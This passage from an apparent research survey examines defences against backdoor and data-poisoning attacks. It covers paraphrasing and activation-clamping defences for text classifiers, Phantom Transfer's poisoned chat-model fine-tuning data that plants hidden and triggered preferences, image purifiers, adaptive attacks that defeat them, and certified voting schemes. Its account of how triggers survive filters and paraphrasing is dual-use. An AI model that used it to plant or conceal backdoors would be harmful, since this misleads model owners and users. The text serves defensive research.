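| None | 100 | 100 | 98.18 | – |
| ONION | 40.30 | 81.31 | 98.02 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Back-translation | 49.94 | 53.79 | 91.64 | 6.1 to 10.3 |
| Common structure | 58.27 | 66.37 | 61.97 | 9.0 to 11.7 |

ONION had no effect on syntactic triggers and little effect on inserted sentences, probably because it tests one word at a time. In an inserted sentence such as "I watched this movie", each word looks natural next to the others.

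Back-translation halved the success of both inserted triggers but hardly affected the syntactic one. Translation tends to preserve clause order, so a sentence that begins with "when" usually still begins with "when" afterwards. Even the defence built specifically for the syntactic attack left it working 62% of the time. Some of those successes are again ordinary errors, since the rewriting also made the classifier wrong on about a fifth of clean sentences. Qi, Li and colleagues consider both rewriting defences impractical because they reduce accuracy.

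Later work has sometimes overstated how well these defences worked. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) credits the two defences with removing many syntactic triggers and achieving "ideal results", but the attack still had a success rate of 91.64% after back-translation.

### Triggers made of style

An attacker can also use a recognisable style, such as that of the Bible or poetry, as the trigger by rewriting text in it. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) uses style and syntax triggers as test cases. It describes the style attack as succeeding more than 90% of the time and resisting ONION.

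Yi and colleagues used four text datasets to test ONION and AttDef, a similar defence that deletes the words that contribute most to the classifier's answer. ONION reduced the attack success rate to between 10% and 48% when the triggers were rare words, but neither defence brought it below 86% when the trigger was a writing style or sentence structure. Biblical paraphrases use different words in each sentence, so there is no fixed word to delete, and deleting a few words leaves the style intact.

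Yi and colleagues' own defence, BadActs, transforms the classifier's internal activations instead of the words. For each neuron, it learns a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ from clean text and forces the activation $a$ into that range:

$$\bar a = \max\{\min\{a, u\},\, l\}$$

Training narrows the ranges as far as possible without changing the classifier's output much on clean text. Across all sixteen tests, the average attack success rate was 23.90% with BadActs, 75.14% with ONION and 71.23% with AttDef. The defender needs access to the model's internals and a small set of clean examples, as with the neural polarizer for images.

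BadActs normally runs a detector first and transforms only the inputs that look suspicious. When Yi and colleagues removed the detector and transformed every input, the attack success rate was only slightly lower than with the detector, at 22.31%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points, from 93.10% to 90.71%.

Rewriting a sentence to add a trigger can also change its meaning, which makes all of these figures harder to interpret. On a dataset of offensive and inoffensive posts, a classifier with no backdoor correctly labelled only 60% of the posts that the attacker had rewritten with the trigger syntax. With two classes, every mistake counts as a success for the attacker, so even a perfect defence would have left an attack success rate of about 40%, compared with 46% for BadActs.

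### Where to paraphrase, and when it backfires

A defender who trains the classifier can paraphrase the training data instead of the inputs. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* compares the two approaches, both using back-translation through French, against a clean-label attack whose trigger is a rare phrase. The second task in the table, MNLI, involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, in per cent.

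| Defence | Film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 / 95.3 | 100.0 / 84.3 |
| Paraphrase the inputs | 42.2 / 85.8 | 22.5 / 79.2 |
| Paraphrase the training data | 35.2 / 87.4 | 13.4 / 82.1 |

Paraphrasing the training data worked better by both measures on both tasks, perhaps because a new classifier is less likely to learn a trigger that survives in only a few examples. But a third of the attacks on film reviews still succeeded, even though they used the kind of trigger that should be easiest to remove by paraphrasing.

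An attacker can also exploit back-translation. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) describes an attack whose trigger is the slightly formal English produced by translating a sentence into another language and back. Translation systems produce this recognisable tone because they learn mostly from news and encyclopaedia articles. A defender who back-translates every input to a model with this backdoor could add the trigger to clean sentences, much as ZIP activated a backdoor that its attacker had trained on purified images.

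### Phantom Transfer: filters and paraphrasing on the same data

Today's language models paraphrase far more fluently than the tools in these experiments. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrasing by one of them, GPT-5.1-mini, as a defence for chat models' fine-tuning data. Their poisoned datasets consist of everyday questions and instructions with short, ordinary-looking answers. A model fine-tuned on one of these datasets learns to be concise, as its owner intends, but also learns to favour a target the attacker chose: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

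Phantom Transfer builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it, such as a preference for owls from strings of numbers. Subliminal learning mostly failed when the data came from a different family of models, but Phantom Transfer works across families.

Draganov and colleagues measured the effect by giving each fine-tuned model 50 versions of the request "Name your favourite ..." and counting how often it named the target. They also made a broader count that included closely related answers, such as Christianity in place of Catholicism. Models fine-tuned on clean data scored close to zero.

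Their main comparison included two kinds of filter. One looks for words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset, and the other uses GPT-5.1-mini to judge the samples. Each had a basic version and an informed version. The informed judge received a full description of the attack, including its target, and the informed word filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference.

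The informed judge flagged 5.8% of the poisoned samples in the United Kingdom dataset, the highest rate of any filter in this comparison. The basic judge flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of the poisoned samples but 7.8% of the samples in a clean dataset, so its flags were useless as evidence of poisoning. However, the basic versions of both filters caught every poisoned sample when tested against a conventional backdoor with a strange trigger word.

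Draganov and colleagues also tried four filters based on a text encoder's internal features, but none of them stopped the attack. A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison reduced mentions of Stalin, one of the four targets, to zero, but the attack still worked for the other three.

For the paraphrasing defence, GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer in the dataset. For instance, in a list of things people forget to buy for a party, "bin liners" became "trash bags". The table compares the result with a control in which Draganov and colleagues removed a random 10% of the samples. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that named the target, followed by the broader count.

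| Model and target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64 / 88 | 66 / 92 | 44 / 74 |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80 / 90 | 64 / 80 | 60 / 44 |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33 / 55 | 22 / 39 | 8 / 37 |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50 / 60 | 56 / 64 | 44 / 52 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66 / 82 | 46 / 72 | 32 / 52 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78 / 64 | 68 / 62 | 24 / 34 |
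| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59 / 63 | 55 / 69 | 22 / 33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, United Kingdom | 36 / 52 | 32 / 26 | 52 / 40 |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from both the informed judge and paraphrasing as marginal. That is fair for the judge, which lowered the average rate of naming the target from 58% to 51%. But it understates the effect of paraphrasing, which lowered the average to 36% and cut the rate by more than half in four of the eight cases. The broader count fell in all eight. They are still right that paraphrasing doesn't stop the attack, since 36% is far above the near-zero rate of a model trained on clean data.

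### How far to trust the individual numbers

The rise from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1 Mini and the United Kingdom looks as if paraphrasing had strengthened the attack. It may be noise. Each rate comes from about 50 answers, so a rate $p$ has a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{50}}$$

or about 7 points for rates in this range. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 10 points. A rise of 16 points is well within what chance could produce, while the fall from 78% to 24% for Reagan is not.

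The broader count gives another reason for doubt. It includes every answer the narrow count does, plus others, so it should not be lower on the same set of answers. But after paraphrasing, GPT-4.1 Mini named the United Kingdom 52% of the time on the narrow count and scored only 40% on the broader one. The two counts presumably come from separate sets of answers, and the gap shows how much the answers vary.

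Results can also vary between fine-tuning runs. GPT-4.1 named Stalin 33% of the time after a random tenth of the data was removed, but only 10% of the time after the basic word filter removed about 4% of it. The two datasets were nearly identical, so the fall to 8% after paraphrasing is weak evidence that paraphrasing helped in that case. The three large falls for GPT-4.1 Mini, of 34, 37 and 54 percentage points, are more convincing.

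### What the poison was, and what it wasn't

Every sample in the main datasets was poisoned, which few real attackers could arrange. The share of poisoned samples matters, because in a separate experiment a dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. For the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, by contrast, the absolute number of poisoned documents determined the outcome. A defender could weaken Phantom Transfer by mixing in clean data, and paraphrasing might work better on a diluted dataset than it did here. A wholly poisoned dataset is also an unfair test for filters that look for outliers, since it has no clean majority to compare the poisoned samples with.

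The planted preference showed whenever someone asked the model for a favourite, so it was not a backdoor, and the model's owner would have a fair chance of noticing it. When Draganov and colleagues questioned the finished models directly, a judge found something wrong in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30% of those of a clean model.

They also built a version with a trigger, in which the model favours Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentions Reagan. Half of its 50,000 training samples were poisoned. The triggered preference survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing, and direct questioning was much worse at exposing it. Both versions only made models express a preference, so the results don't show whether paraphrasing would also fail against a more harmful backdoor, such as one that makes a model write insecure code.

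Draganov and colleagues suggest that during their original training, language models learn shared associations between a target and subtle patterns of wording and framing. Poisoned answers could then point towards the target without mentioning it. This explanation fits the findings that the effect survived when another model changed the wording, and that it was stronger for open-ended requests, such as one for a story, than for questions with a single right answer. The researchers have not identified the features responsible.

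If the explanation is right, the signal lies partly in what an answer includes and how it treats the subject. The party list still contained ice, rubbish bags and extension cords after GPT-5.1-mini reworded it. A useful paraphraser has to preserve that content, so it can replace every possible trigger word and still pass on a signal in the content.

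## Why good test results do not amount to a guarantee

A low attack success rate shows that a defence worked well against the triggers and images used in the test. A guarantee would also have to cover untested triggers, including those an attacker designs after studying the defence.

### What a guarantee would say

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a class of triggers, such as all those that change an image by less than some amount. A guarantee for a transformation $T$ and a classifier $f$ would be a proof that, for every trigger $A$ in the class,

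$$\Pr[f(T(A(x))) = f(T(x))] \ge 1-\eta$$

where $\eta$ is a stated failure rate, such as 0.05. The classifier would then nearly always give the same answer with the trigger as without it. That answer could still be wrong, as it often would be if $T$ replaced every image with a grey square, so the defender also has to check accuracy on purified clean images.

Many purifiers add random noise, so two runs on the same clean image can lead to different answers. For these it is easier to compare probabilities, and to require for each class $c$ that

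$$\big|\Pr[f(T(A(x)))=c]-\Pr[f(T(x))=c]\big| \le \eta$$

One possible proof assumes that the trigger changes an image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, that the purifier $T$ always maps two images this close to outputs within a distance $r$ of each other, and that the classifier gives the same answer for every image within $r$ of $T(x)$. The trigger then can't change the answer. However, the second and third assumptions would have to be proven for the purifier's generative model and the classifier, and practical purifiers have neither these proofs nor a limit on the trigger.

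Many experiments let the trigger change each pixel value by at most 8/255, but a real attacker can exceed that limit. A sticker, for example, changes the pixels it covers by far more. Wang and colleagues concede that ECLIPSE is less effective against poisons that filter the whole image with no limit on the size of the change, because diffusion purifiers can remove only perturbations of limited size.

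The usual argument for the generative model is that it turns any input into a natural image. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote a formula from earlier work for the chance that an ideal diffusion purifier turns an input $x$ into an output $\hat{x}$. In simplified notation, it is

$$\Pr(\hat{x} \mid x) \propto p(\hat{x})\, e^{-\lVert \hat{x}-x \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where $p(\hat{x})$ is the probability of $\hat{x}$ among natural images and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Likely outputs are both natural and close to the input, so an unnatural trigger should tend to disappear. But the formula assumes that the network has learned the distribution of natural images perfectly. A real network only approximates it, and Kassis and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit the errors.

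Even a faint remnant of the trigger matters if the classifier is sensitive to it. In the supplied-model setting, the attacker trained the classifier, so the defender can't assume that it ignores small differences. The theorem about ZIP doesn't cover the classifier either.

### How much a layer of noise can hide

For purifiers that begin by adding Gaussian noise, one bound holds regardless of the network and the classifier. It uses the total variation distance, which measures how well the best possible test can tell two probability distributions apart, from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (always right).

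Take two images that differ by $\delta$, and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of both. The distance between the two resulting distributions is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The denoiser and the classifier work only from the noisy image, and no processing can make two distributions easier to tell apart. The distance is therefore a valid $\eta$ for the condition on probabilities, even if an attacker built the classifier.

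Enough noise to hide a small change to every pixel would leave very little of the picture. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, counting three colours per pixel. If black is 0 and white is 1, a change of 8/255 in every value gives $\lVert\delta\rVert = 0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. Noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ makes a photograph look very grainy, but the total variation distance between the noisy versions of the original and changed images is still above 0.999. Reducing that distance to 0.1 requires a $\sigma$ of about 6.9, almost seven times the whole range from black to white.

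Noise eight times as strong as the change in each value hides the change in any single value. But someone who knows the pattern can still detect it by adding up the evidence from all 3,072 values. The signal then grows 3,072 times, while the random errors partly cancel and grow only about 55 times. This leaves the two images almost seven standard deviations apart.

At $\sigma = 0.25$, a distance of at most 0.1 allows only changes with $\lVert\delta\rVert$ up to about 0.063. Spread evenly over the whole image, a change of that size alters each value by less than a third of one brightness level. Turning a patch of two by two pixels from black to white changes only 12 values, but its $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is 3.46, twice that of the faint pattern.

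Cleaning training data makes the bound weaker still. A new classifier learns from all the purified images together, so the bound depends on the difference between the whole poisoned dataset and the whole clean one. For 500 poisoned images, $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is $\sqrt{500}$ times as large as for one image, or about 38.9. The table shows the distance for the 8/255 change at several noise levels.

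| Noise $\sigma$ | One image | 500 images together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.9995 | almost 1 |
| 0.62 | 0.84 | almost 1 |
| 6.9 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 155 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

The value 0.13 corresponds to 75 steps of the standard noise schedule, which Bhat and colleagues used for PureGen's diffusion version in one of their main scenarios. The value 0.62 corresponds to 300 steps, the most that Lee and Kim (2023) tried in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell steadily as they raised the number of steps from 30 to 300, so even the noisiest setting they tried gives no useful bound.

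The growth with the number of images fits the PureGen result, in which an attack that mostly failed with 500 poisoned images often succeeded with 5,000. Zhou and colleagues consider a "residual backdoor", which the new model learns from the features that remain after purification. The full trigger does not necessarily activate this backdoor.

Wang and colleagues proved that noise never widens the gap between poisoned and clean data. Their proof also gives an expression for how fast the gap shrinks, but that expression depends on the two data distributions, which nobody knows. For a single pair of images, the formula above gives an exact value, which is close to 1 at usable noise levels.

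This bound doesn't cover some purifiers, because information from the input can bypass the noise. ZIP returns to the blurred input at every step. SemPurify, by Yu and colleagues, uses a trusted image-tagging model to extract tags and detailed features from the suspect image before blurring it, then uses both to guide the restoration. Yu and colleagues show that the tags are fairly stable. When they added a trigger meant to get a church classified as a dog, the tagging model produced two new tags, "daylight" and "lead to", neither of them about dogs.

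The detailed features seem to carry more of the trigger than the tags do. In a test on Imagenette with a faint cartoon elephant as the trigger, the attack succeeded 0.31% of the time when SemPurify used only the tags and 6.96% when it used only the features. The features also kept more of the genuine picture, and the classifier was right on 72.58% of the triggered images with the features alone, compared with 60.22% with the tags alone.

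### Why purifiers still work in tests

A distance close to 1 means that the best possible test could detect the trigger. That test is given both images in advance and only has to identify which one it received. A backdoored classifier has to recognise a trigger it learned from examples, in photographs that differ in many other ways. If the classifier relies on fine texture and the denoiser happens to smooth that texture away, the attack fails even though other traces of the trigger remain.

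Many standard attacks are easy to disrupt by transforming the input. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, observed that most of them use a trigger with the same appearance and position in every image. They showed that such attacks are vulnerable when the trigger in a test image differs from the one used in training, so a purifier only has to change the trigger enough that the two no longer match. The paper also discusses how attackers could reduce this weakness, which is therefore specific to the attacks of the time rather than common to all backdoors.

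*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small perturbations that mislead a model without a backdoor. The purifiers rarely restored the original image and more often weakened the perturbation by smoothing it or pushing it in a consistent direction. What remains may not affect a classifier trained on ordinary images, but it might still affect one trained by an attacker.

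A purifier's success varies from one set of images to another, as we would expect if it depends on which cue the classifier uses. Yu and colleagues tested several purifiers against the Blended attack, including SampDetox, which adds weak noise everywhere and strong noise where a visible trigger seems likely. The table gives the attack success rate and then the share of triggered images that the model classified correctly, both in per cent.

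| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 / 10.00 | 99.77 / 10.26 |
| SampDetox | 0.72 / 69.17 | 97.71 / 1.90 |
| DataElixir | 0.97 / 64.84 | 96.66 / 3.12 |
| ZIP | 1.60 / 58.14 | 4.58 / 77.47 |
| SemPurify | 1.17 / 82.84 | 0.28 / 82.64 |

SampDetox had the lowest attack success rate on CIFAR-10 but was nearly useless against the same kind of attack on Imagenette, so testing only on CIFAR-10 would have given a misleading ranking.

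Image size may be part of the reason. Imagenette images have 64 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so a pattern of the same strength per value has a $\lVert\delta\rVert$ eight times as large, and hiding it takes eight times as much noise. Yu and colleagues could still see the pattern in images that SampDetox had purified. The cause may be different for DataElixir, which changes an image only if its detector flags it.

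### A codebook passes more than enough for a trigger

PureVQ-GAN adds no noise, so the bound on total variation distance doesn't apply. Branch and colleagues argue that its 576-bit bottleneck (64 grid positions of 9 bits each) has room for a natural image but not for a poison signal as well. They present this as an insight and don't prove it.

One bit is enough to indicate to the classifier whether a trigger is present. To block every trigger, the autoencoder would have to use all 576 bits for other information in every image, and nothing in its training ensures that. It learns to use bits for whatever reduces the reconstruction error, and a conspicuous trigger affects that error substantially. A white patch of four by four pixels covers about one position of the grid. Photographs contain plenty of white, so the list probably has an entry that can represent the patch.

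Even the smaller codebook of 64 entries, which stopped the faint perturbations in tests, lets through 384 bits, more than enough for a trigger.

A guarantee for a codebook is possible in principle, because a trigger that changes no entry in the grid has no effect on the output. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances from the encoder's vector to the nearest and second-nearest entries, and let $L$ be a proven limit on how fast that vector changes as the image changes. The choice of entry can't change as long as

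$$L\,\lVert\delta\rVert < \frac{d_2-d_1}{2}$$

If this held at all 64 positions, the image would be safe from every trigger up to that size. Branch and colleagues report neither $L$ nor the distances. Ordinary networks usually have a very large $L$, and some positions are bound to lie close to the border between two entries, so the trigger size that is provably safe might be tiny.

The claimed signal-to-noise ratio of more than 40 decibels, or a typical error of about 2.5 brightness levels, raises a separate doubt. For a quantity that follows a bell curve with variance $s^2$, the fewest bits that can bring the average squared error down to $D$ is

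$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(\frac{s^2}{D}\right)$$

If pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the brightness range, reaching 40 decibels takes about 4.6 bits per independent quantity. At that rate, 576 bits can describe about 124 quantities. Those 124 numbers would have to determine all 3,072 values in the picture to within 2.5 levels. This estimate is rough because photographs don't follow bell curves, but it makes the 40-decibel figure hard to believe for images the autoencoder hasn't seen.

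Other purifiers give a rough comparison. On images without triggers, Yu and colleagues measured average ratios of 21.8 decibels for DataElixir, 24.8 for ZIP, 26.5 for SampDetox and 28.1 for SemPurify. These four all receive far more than 576 bits about each image. BDMAE, which repaints only suspicious regions, exceeded 40 decibels on images warped by WaNet, but it left most of each picture unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 the attack still worked 57.27% of the time.

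Memorisation could explain the figure. Telling 50,000 training images apart takes only 16 bits, and the largest version of PureVQ-GAN has 300 million parameters, enough to store all the images. But the training set contained the poisoned images, so a network that had memorised it might reproduce their perturbations too.

It also matters which image the ratio refers to, and Branch and colleagues don't specify this. Suppose a perturbation changes every value by 8 levels and the output differs from the poisoned input by only 2.5 levels. The output must then still be at least 5.5 levels away from the clean original, so most of the perturbation has survived. Whichever image the ratio refers to, an average over a dataset that is 99% clean wouldn't show whether this had happened. One average can't establish both high fidelity and thorough purification, which conflict with each other.

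### Triggers that belong in the picture

The formula for an ideal diffusion purifier favours outputs that are natural and close to the input. A photograph of someone wearing sunglasses already meets both criteria, so if sunglasses are the trigger, nothing in the formula would make even a perfect purifier remove them.

Researchers call triggers such as sunglasses, tattoos and masks semantic triggers. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, imagine a face-recognition system that lets in anyone with a particular tattoo. They planted backdoors with all three triggers in models trained on celebrity photographs, then tried six defences that retrain the backdoored model on a small set of clean images. Their own, PGBD, finds the direction in the model's internal features that leads from each class towards the attacker's target, and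 penalises movement in that direction.

The table compares PGBD with plain retraining and with FT-SAM, a more elaborate form of retraining. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Trigger | No defence | Plain retraining | FT-SAM | PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 86.19 / 93.33 | 74.45 / 98.33 | 25.97 / 89.35 | 4.97 / 71.67 |
| Tattoo | 72.10 / 78.40 | 31.85 / 92.31 | 9.23 / 92.30 | 2.40 / 86.53 |
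| Mask | 99.69 / 69.23 | 21.10 / 73.07 | 48.19 / 75.90 | 3.33 / 63.46 |

Amula and colleagues describe PGBD as the first successful defence against semantic triggers. Of the three defences compared, it stopped the most attacks in every test. But with the sunglasses trigger it lowered the model's accuracy by almost 22 points, and with the tattoo trigger FT-SAM stopped nearly as many attacks and left the model more accurate. These defences have an advantage over a purifier because they can train the model not to identify people by their sunglasses, while leaving the sunglasses in the picture.

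A purifier that removed sunglasses from every face might be harmless for a system that identifies people, but it would ruin one that checks whether drivers are wearing glasses. Whether something is a trigger or legitimate content depends on the task, and a general-purpose purifier has no information about the task.

The cartoon triggers that Yu and colleagues used are an easier case for a purifier. Their attack is called Semantic Blended because it mixes a recognisable picture, Hello Kitty or a blue elephant, faintly into the whole image. A faint cartoon across a church still looks unnatural, so a purifier can treat it as a flaw. Even so, the attack succeeded against SemPurify between 2.37% and 6.11% of the time on three sets of images, compared with 0.15% to 1.17% for a pattern of random noise.

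Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to something else. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, so a defender can't easily say what is wrong with those images.

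An attacker may not need to poison anything, because some patterns that nobody planted behave like triggers by most definitions. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", because of what that class looks like in the training data. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.

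Every defence therefore rests on some assumption, stated or not, and fails when an attack violates it. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume: that the model's features separate poisoned samples from clean ones, that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, that poisoned samples don't help accuracy on clean data, or that enough clean examples support each useful feature. Some defences with certificates rely on the last assumption.

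They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature $\varphi$, let $g_\varphi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it. The output might be, for instance, how confidently the model gives the label in the dataset. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

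$$s_\varphi(k) = g_\varphi(k+1) - g_\varphi(k)$$

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical filter uses an approximation that needs less computation to find the examples that share the strongest feature, and they prove that the approach works if the assumption holds. They reason that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger itself, and that a defence has no reason to single out the weaker one. A model's owner might disagree, since an attacker is known to be interested in the planted trigger.

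The argument about detection also applies to transformations. A purifier doesn't have to identify poisoned images, but it does have to separate the features to keep from those to remove. If a hat is the trigger, removing it means removing hats in general, which damages every clean picture of a hat. Practical purifiers are built on the assumption that triggers are fainter, finer or less natural than the content that matters, which is true of the attacks in most tests.

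### What happened when attackers took the purifier into account

Purifiers have a longer record against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to mislead a model with no backdoor. Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of altered images that the model still classifies correctly. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* noted that earlier purifiers did badly against adaptive attacks, attributed this to the generative models of the time, and proposed DiffPure, a purifier that uses diffusion models instead.

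Lee and Kim questioned how researchers had tested such purifiers. An attacker usually finds a harmful change by calculating how changing each pixel affects the model's error. Doing this through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so researchers had used approximations. Lee and Kim used more accurate calculations on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. ADP and GDMP also purify by adding and removing noise, while DISCO uses another kind of network.

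| Purifier | With the earlier approximations | With the calculations by Lee and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| ADP | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO | 47.18 | 0.00 |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* helps to explain why good test results are not a guarantee. A common approximation in attacks treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. That is nearly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably. An attack that uses the approximation can therefore fail because its calculation is wrong, and testers can mistake that failure for protection.

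*DiffAttack* (2023) later showed that purifiers with short diffusion runs were easier to attack, while long runs lowered accuracy on clean images. *ADBM* (2024) judged the adaptive tests of DiffPure still insufficient and warned of a "false sense of security". *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that testing a random purifier once per image understates the risk, because an attacker can submit the same image again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

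Kassis and colleagues corrected further errors in how earlier attacks had calculated the purifier's response. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19% when they counted an image as a failure if any of its repeated purifications failed. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies recovered some of the lost accuracy, but smooth changes spread across neighbouring pixels brought robust accuracy to about 0% even with the vote. These changes keep the image looking similar to the original for a human viewer, but they don't obey a strict limit per pixel, so this result isn't directly comparable with Lee and Kim's figures.

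A newer purifier may resist attacks better. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under the attack by Kassis and colleagues, and substantially more for its own method. Because DiffPure's robustness figures fell over the years, this result needs confirmation from researchers who try to break the method.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, asked where the protection came from. The standard explanation was that noise narrows the gap between clean and altered images. This effect is proven, but they argue that it had never been shown to account for the robustness. When they gave the attacker the random numbers that the purifier would use, two diffusion purifiers lost most of their robustness. If the noise had simply removed the changes, knowing those numbers should have helped the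 attacker much less. They conclude that randomness protects mainly by making the best attack hard to find, and that the ability to remove the perturbation "can be weak".

The figures don't carry over directly to backdoors. An attacker who makes adversarial examples can tailor the change to each image, whereas a backdoor attacker must choose a trigger before training and may not know which purifier the defender will use. But an attacker who supplies the model can also train it to respond to whatever the purifier leaves behind, as Shi and colleagues did against ZIP. The purifier's randomness probably protects less well here, because the model can learn the traces that recur across runs.

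Few adaptive tests of backdoor and poisoning purifiers exist, and the purifiers' designers ran most of them. Wang and colleagues aimed an attack at ECLIPSE, and the model trained on the purified data reached 82.62% accuracy, compared with 25.93% without a defence. But plain JPEG compression, which the attack didn't target, did almost as well, at 80.98%. The attack also used a classifier built from the diffusion model's network as a stand-in for the purifier's actual denoising process. The work on DiffPure showed that a stand-in can make a defence look stronger than it is.

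A purifier can perform much worse in other researchers' tests than in its developers' own. In CIFAR-10 tests by Zhou and colleagues, who developed DataElixir, the average attack success rate after cleaning was 1.51%. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested DataElixir against a new attack on three sets of images. DataElixir lowered the attack success rate from 98.27% to 78.28%, from 72.44% to 51.20% and from 97.56% to 81.50%.

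Yu and colleagues tested SemPurify on image classifiers against five attacks that predate it. Its low attack success rates are therefore evidence about attackers who don't know the defence. An adaptive test could start with the detailed features that SemPurify extracts from the suspect image, since they reach the restoration model without passing through the blur.

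## Defences with certificates and what they cost

A defence can answer every input without flagging any and also provide a certificate, a proof that a given prediction can't change under any attack within a stated limit. Such a defence takes a vote across many models or many noisy copies instead of relying on one transformed input. The proof only has to limit how many votes an attacker can change, so it doesn't depend on what a generative model removes.

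### Splitting the data among many classifiers

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into $k$ parts with no samples in common, train one classifier on each part, and return the class with the most votes. They assign each sample to a part using a hash function, which turns the sample into a number. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. The assignment depends only on the sample itself, so adding a sample changes only one part. They also fix the order of the samples and the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same classifier. One added sample can therefore change only one vote.

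Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a photograph. 32 choose "horse", 10 choose "deer", and the other 8 are spread over other classes. The attacker does best by turning horse votes into deer votes, since each switch cuts the lead by two. After 10 switches the vote is 22 to 20, and after 11 it is 21 to 21. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class that comes first in a fixed list. The prediction survives 11 added samples if "horse" comes before "deer" in the list, and 10 if it comes after. In general, the number of changes that a prediction for class $c$ survives is

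$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for $c$, and the term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ gives one extra vote to a rival that would win a tie.

Adding or removing a sample counts as one change. Altering a sample counts as two, because it removes the old version and adds a new one, possibly in a different part. A lead of 32 to 10 therefore survives only five altered images.

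The proof holds for any fixed input, including one with a trigger. If the poisoning stays within the limit, classifiers trained on the poisoned data give a triggered image the same answer that classifiers trained on the clean data would give. The trigger can have any size or shape, because the limit applies only to training samples. The defender can compute $\rho$ from the votes of the trained classifiers, without the clean data.

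The answer can still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection against backdoors assumes the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained on clean data. The tennis ball in the experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues would violate that assumption.

### How many poisoned images the vote survives

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and MNIST (handwritten digits). The median certificate is how many images can be added or removed while the vote stays provably correct for half of the test images. Accuracies are in per cent.

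| Images | Classifiers | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16 | 56.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65 | 35.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52 | 23.20 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20 | 73.94 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.90 | 35.64 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85 | 76.97 |
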